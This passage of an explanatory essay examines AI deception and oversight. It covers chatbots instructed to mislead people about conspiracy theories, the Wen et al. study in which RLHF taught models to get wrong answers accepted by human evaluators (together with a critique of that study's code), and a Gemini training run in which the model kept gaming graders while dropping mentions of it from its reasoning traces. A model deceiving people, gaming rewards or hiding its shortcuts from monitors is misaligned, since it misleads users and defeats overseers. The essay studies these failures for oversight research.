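Afterwards, the researchers told participants who had heard arguments for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is encouraging, but participants received the disclosure and correction together, immediately after the deception, so we can't tell how much disclosure alone would have achieved. The models that argued against the theories were also instructed to persuade. If all participants had known about these instructions from the start, they might have discounted the true arguments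 as much as the false ones. Disclosure would be more informative in ordinary use, where it would distinguish the few assistants with such instructions from the majority without them.

### Training on human approval

A model may also learn to mislead without anyone telling it to. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The ratings stand in for correctness, but people rate some wrong answers highly.

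Suppose people approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that a model is right half the time. People then approve 65% of its answers. If training makes the model right 60% of the time, approval rises to 70%. If training instead makes wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 60% of them, approval rises to 75% with no gain in correctness. A process that rewards approval will favour the second change whenever it is easier to achieve or, as here, raises approval more.

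Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In the reading task, 35 people experienced in such work saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

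The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on ratings of answers to this kind of question and once on general ratings from users of a chatbot website. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks students made in a pilot study.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
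|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. A greater willingness to accept answers probably doesn't fully explain this, because it would also have made people reject fewer right answers.

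Participants did not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. At 240 words a minute, someone could read only about a fifth of a passage in three minutes and would have to rely on the model's argument for the rest. Overseers with more time might be harder to mislead.

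The model's arguments seem to have changed after RLHF in ways that hid mistakes. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which participants noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people most often caught ChatGPT's mistakes by noticing contradictions, so training a model on approval may remove the flaw that readers are best at spotting. After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs were also harder to read and more likely to pass the participants' own tests.

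To check that the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Doubts about the training experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result. After correcting the problems in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claim.

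Chandna and colleagues reran only one setting and acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive. They don't rule out that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how much this incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

The criticism mainly concerns how the models came to mislead people. Participants still accepted far more wrong outputs from the later models than from the earlier ones. If the faults are confined to the training, that result would be evidence about people's ability to catch errors in convincing outputs, even if normal training seldom produces such outputs. The figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points should not be used as estimates of RLHF's effect on commercial models.

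What a faithful explanation would have revealed is also less clear here than in the conspiracy experiments. Nobody had told the model to deceive, and it may have had no deceptive aim to report. A detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their model. On the reading task, a faithful explanation might have shown that the model was guessing, which would have warned any reader. If it showed instead that the model had misread a sentence, it would have helped only readers who found that sentence in the passage. The programs came with no explanations to make more faithful.

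### Penalising shortcuts in written reasoning

Training can also change what a model reveals in its reasoning trace. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means gaming the way a task is graded instead of doing the task.

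The model mentioned shortcuts less often but kept taking them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's traces, while signs of shortcuts appeared 26% more often in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

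Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number grew by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted the shortcuts mentioned in the traces would conclude that the model was behaving slightly better, when it was behaving worse. Even a reader who never missed a mention would catch only 64% of the shortcuts at the end, compared with 89% at the start. Training or paying overseers to read more carefully could not raise that limit, because the traces don't mention the remaining shortcuts.

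The result comes from a small run that was not part of any released model and involved no human readers. In a similar run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa use this example to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Here a faithful trace would have exposed the problem, since a reader only had to see the shortcut mentioned and know that it was not allowed. The shortcuts also left signs in the model's solutions, so an overseer who inspected those solutions could have caught some shortcuts that the trace omitted.
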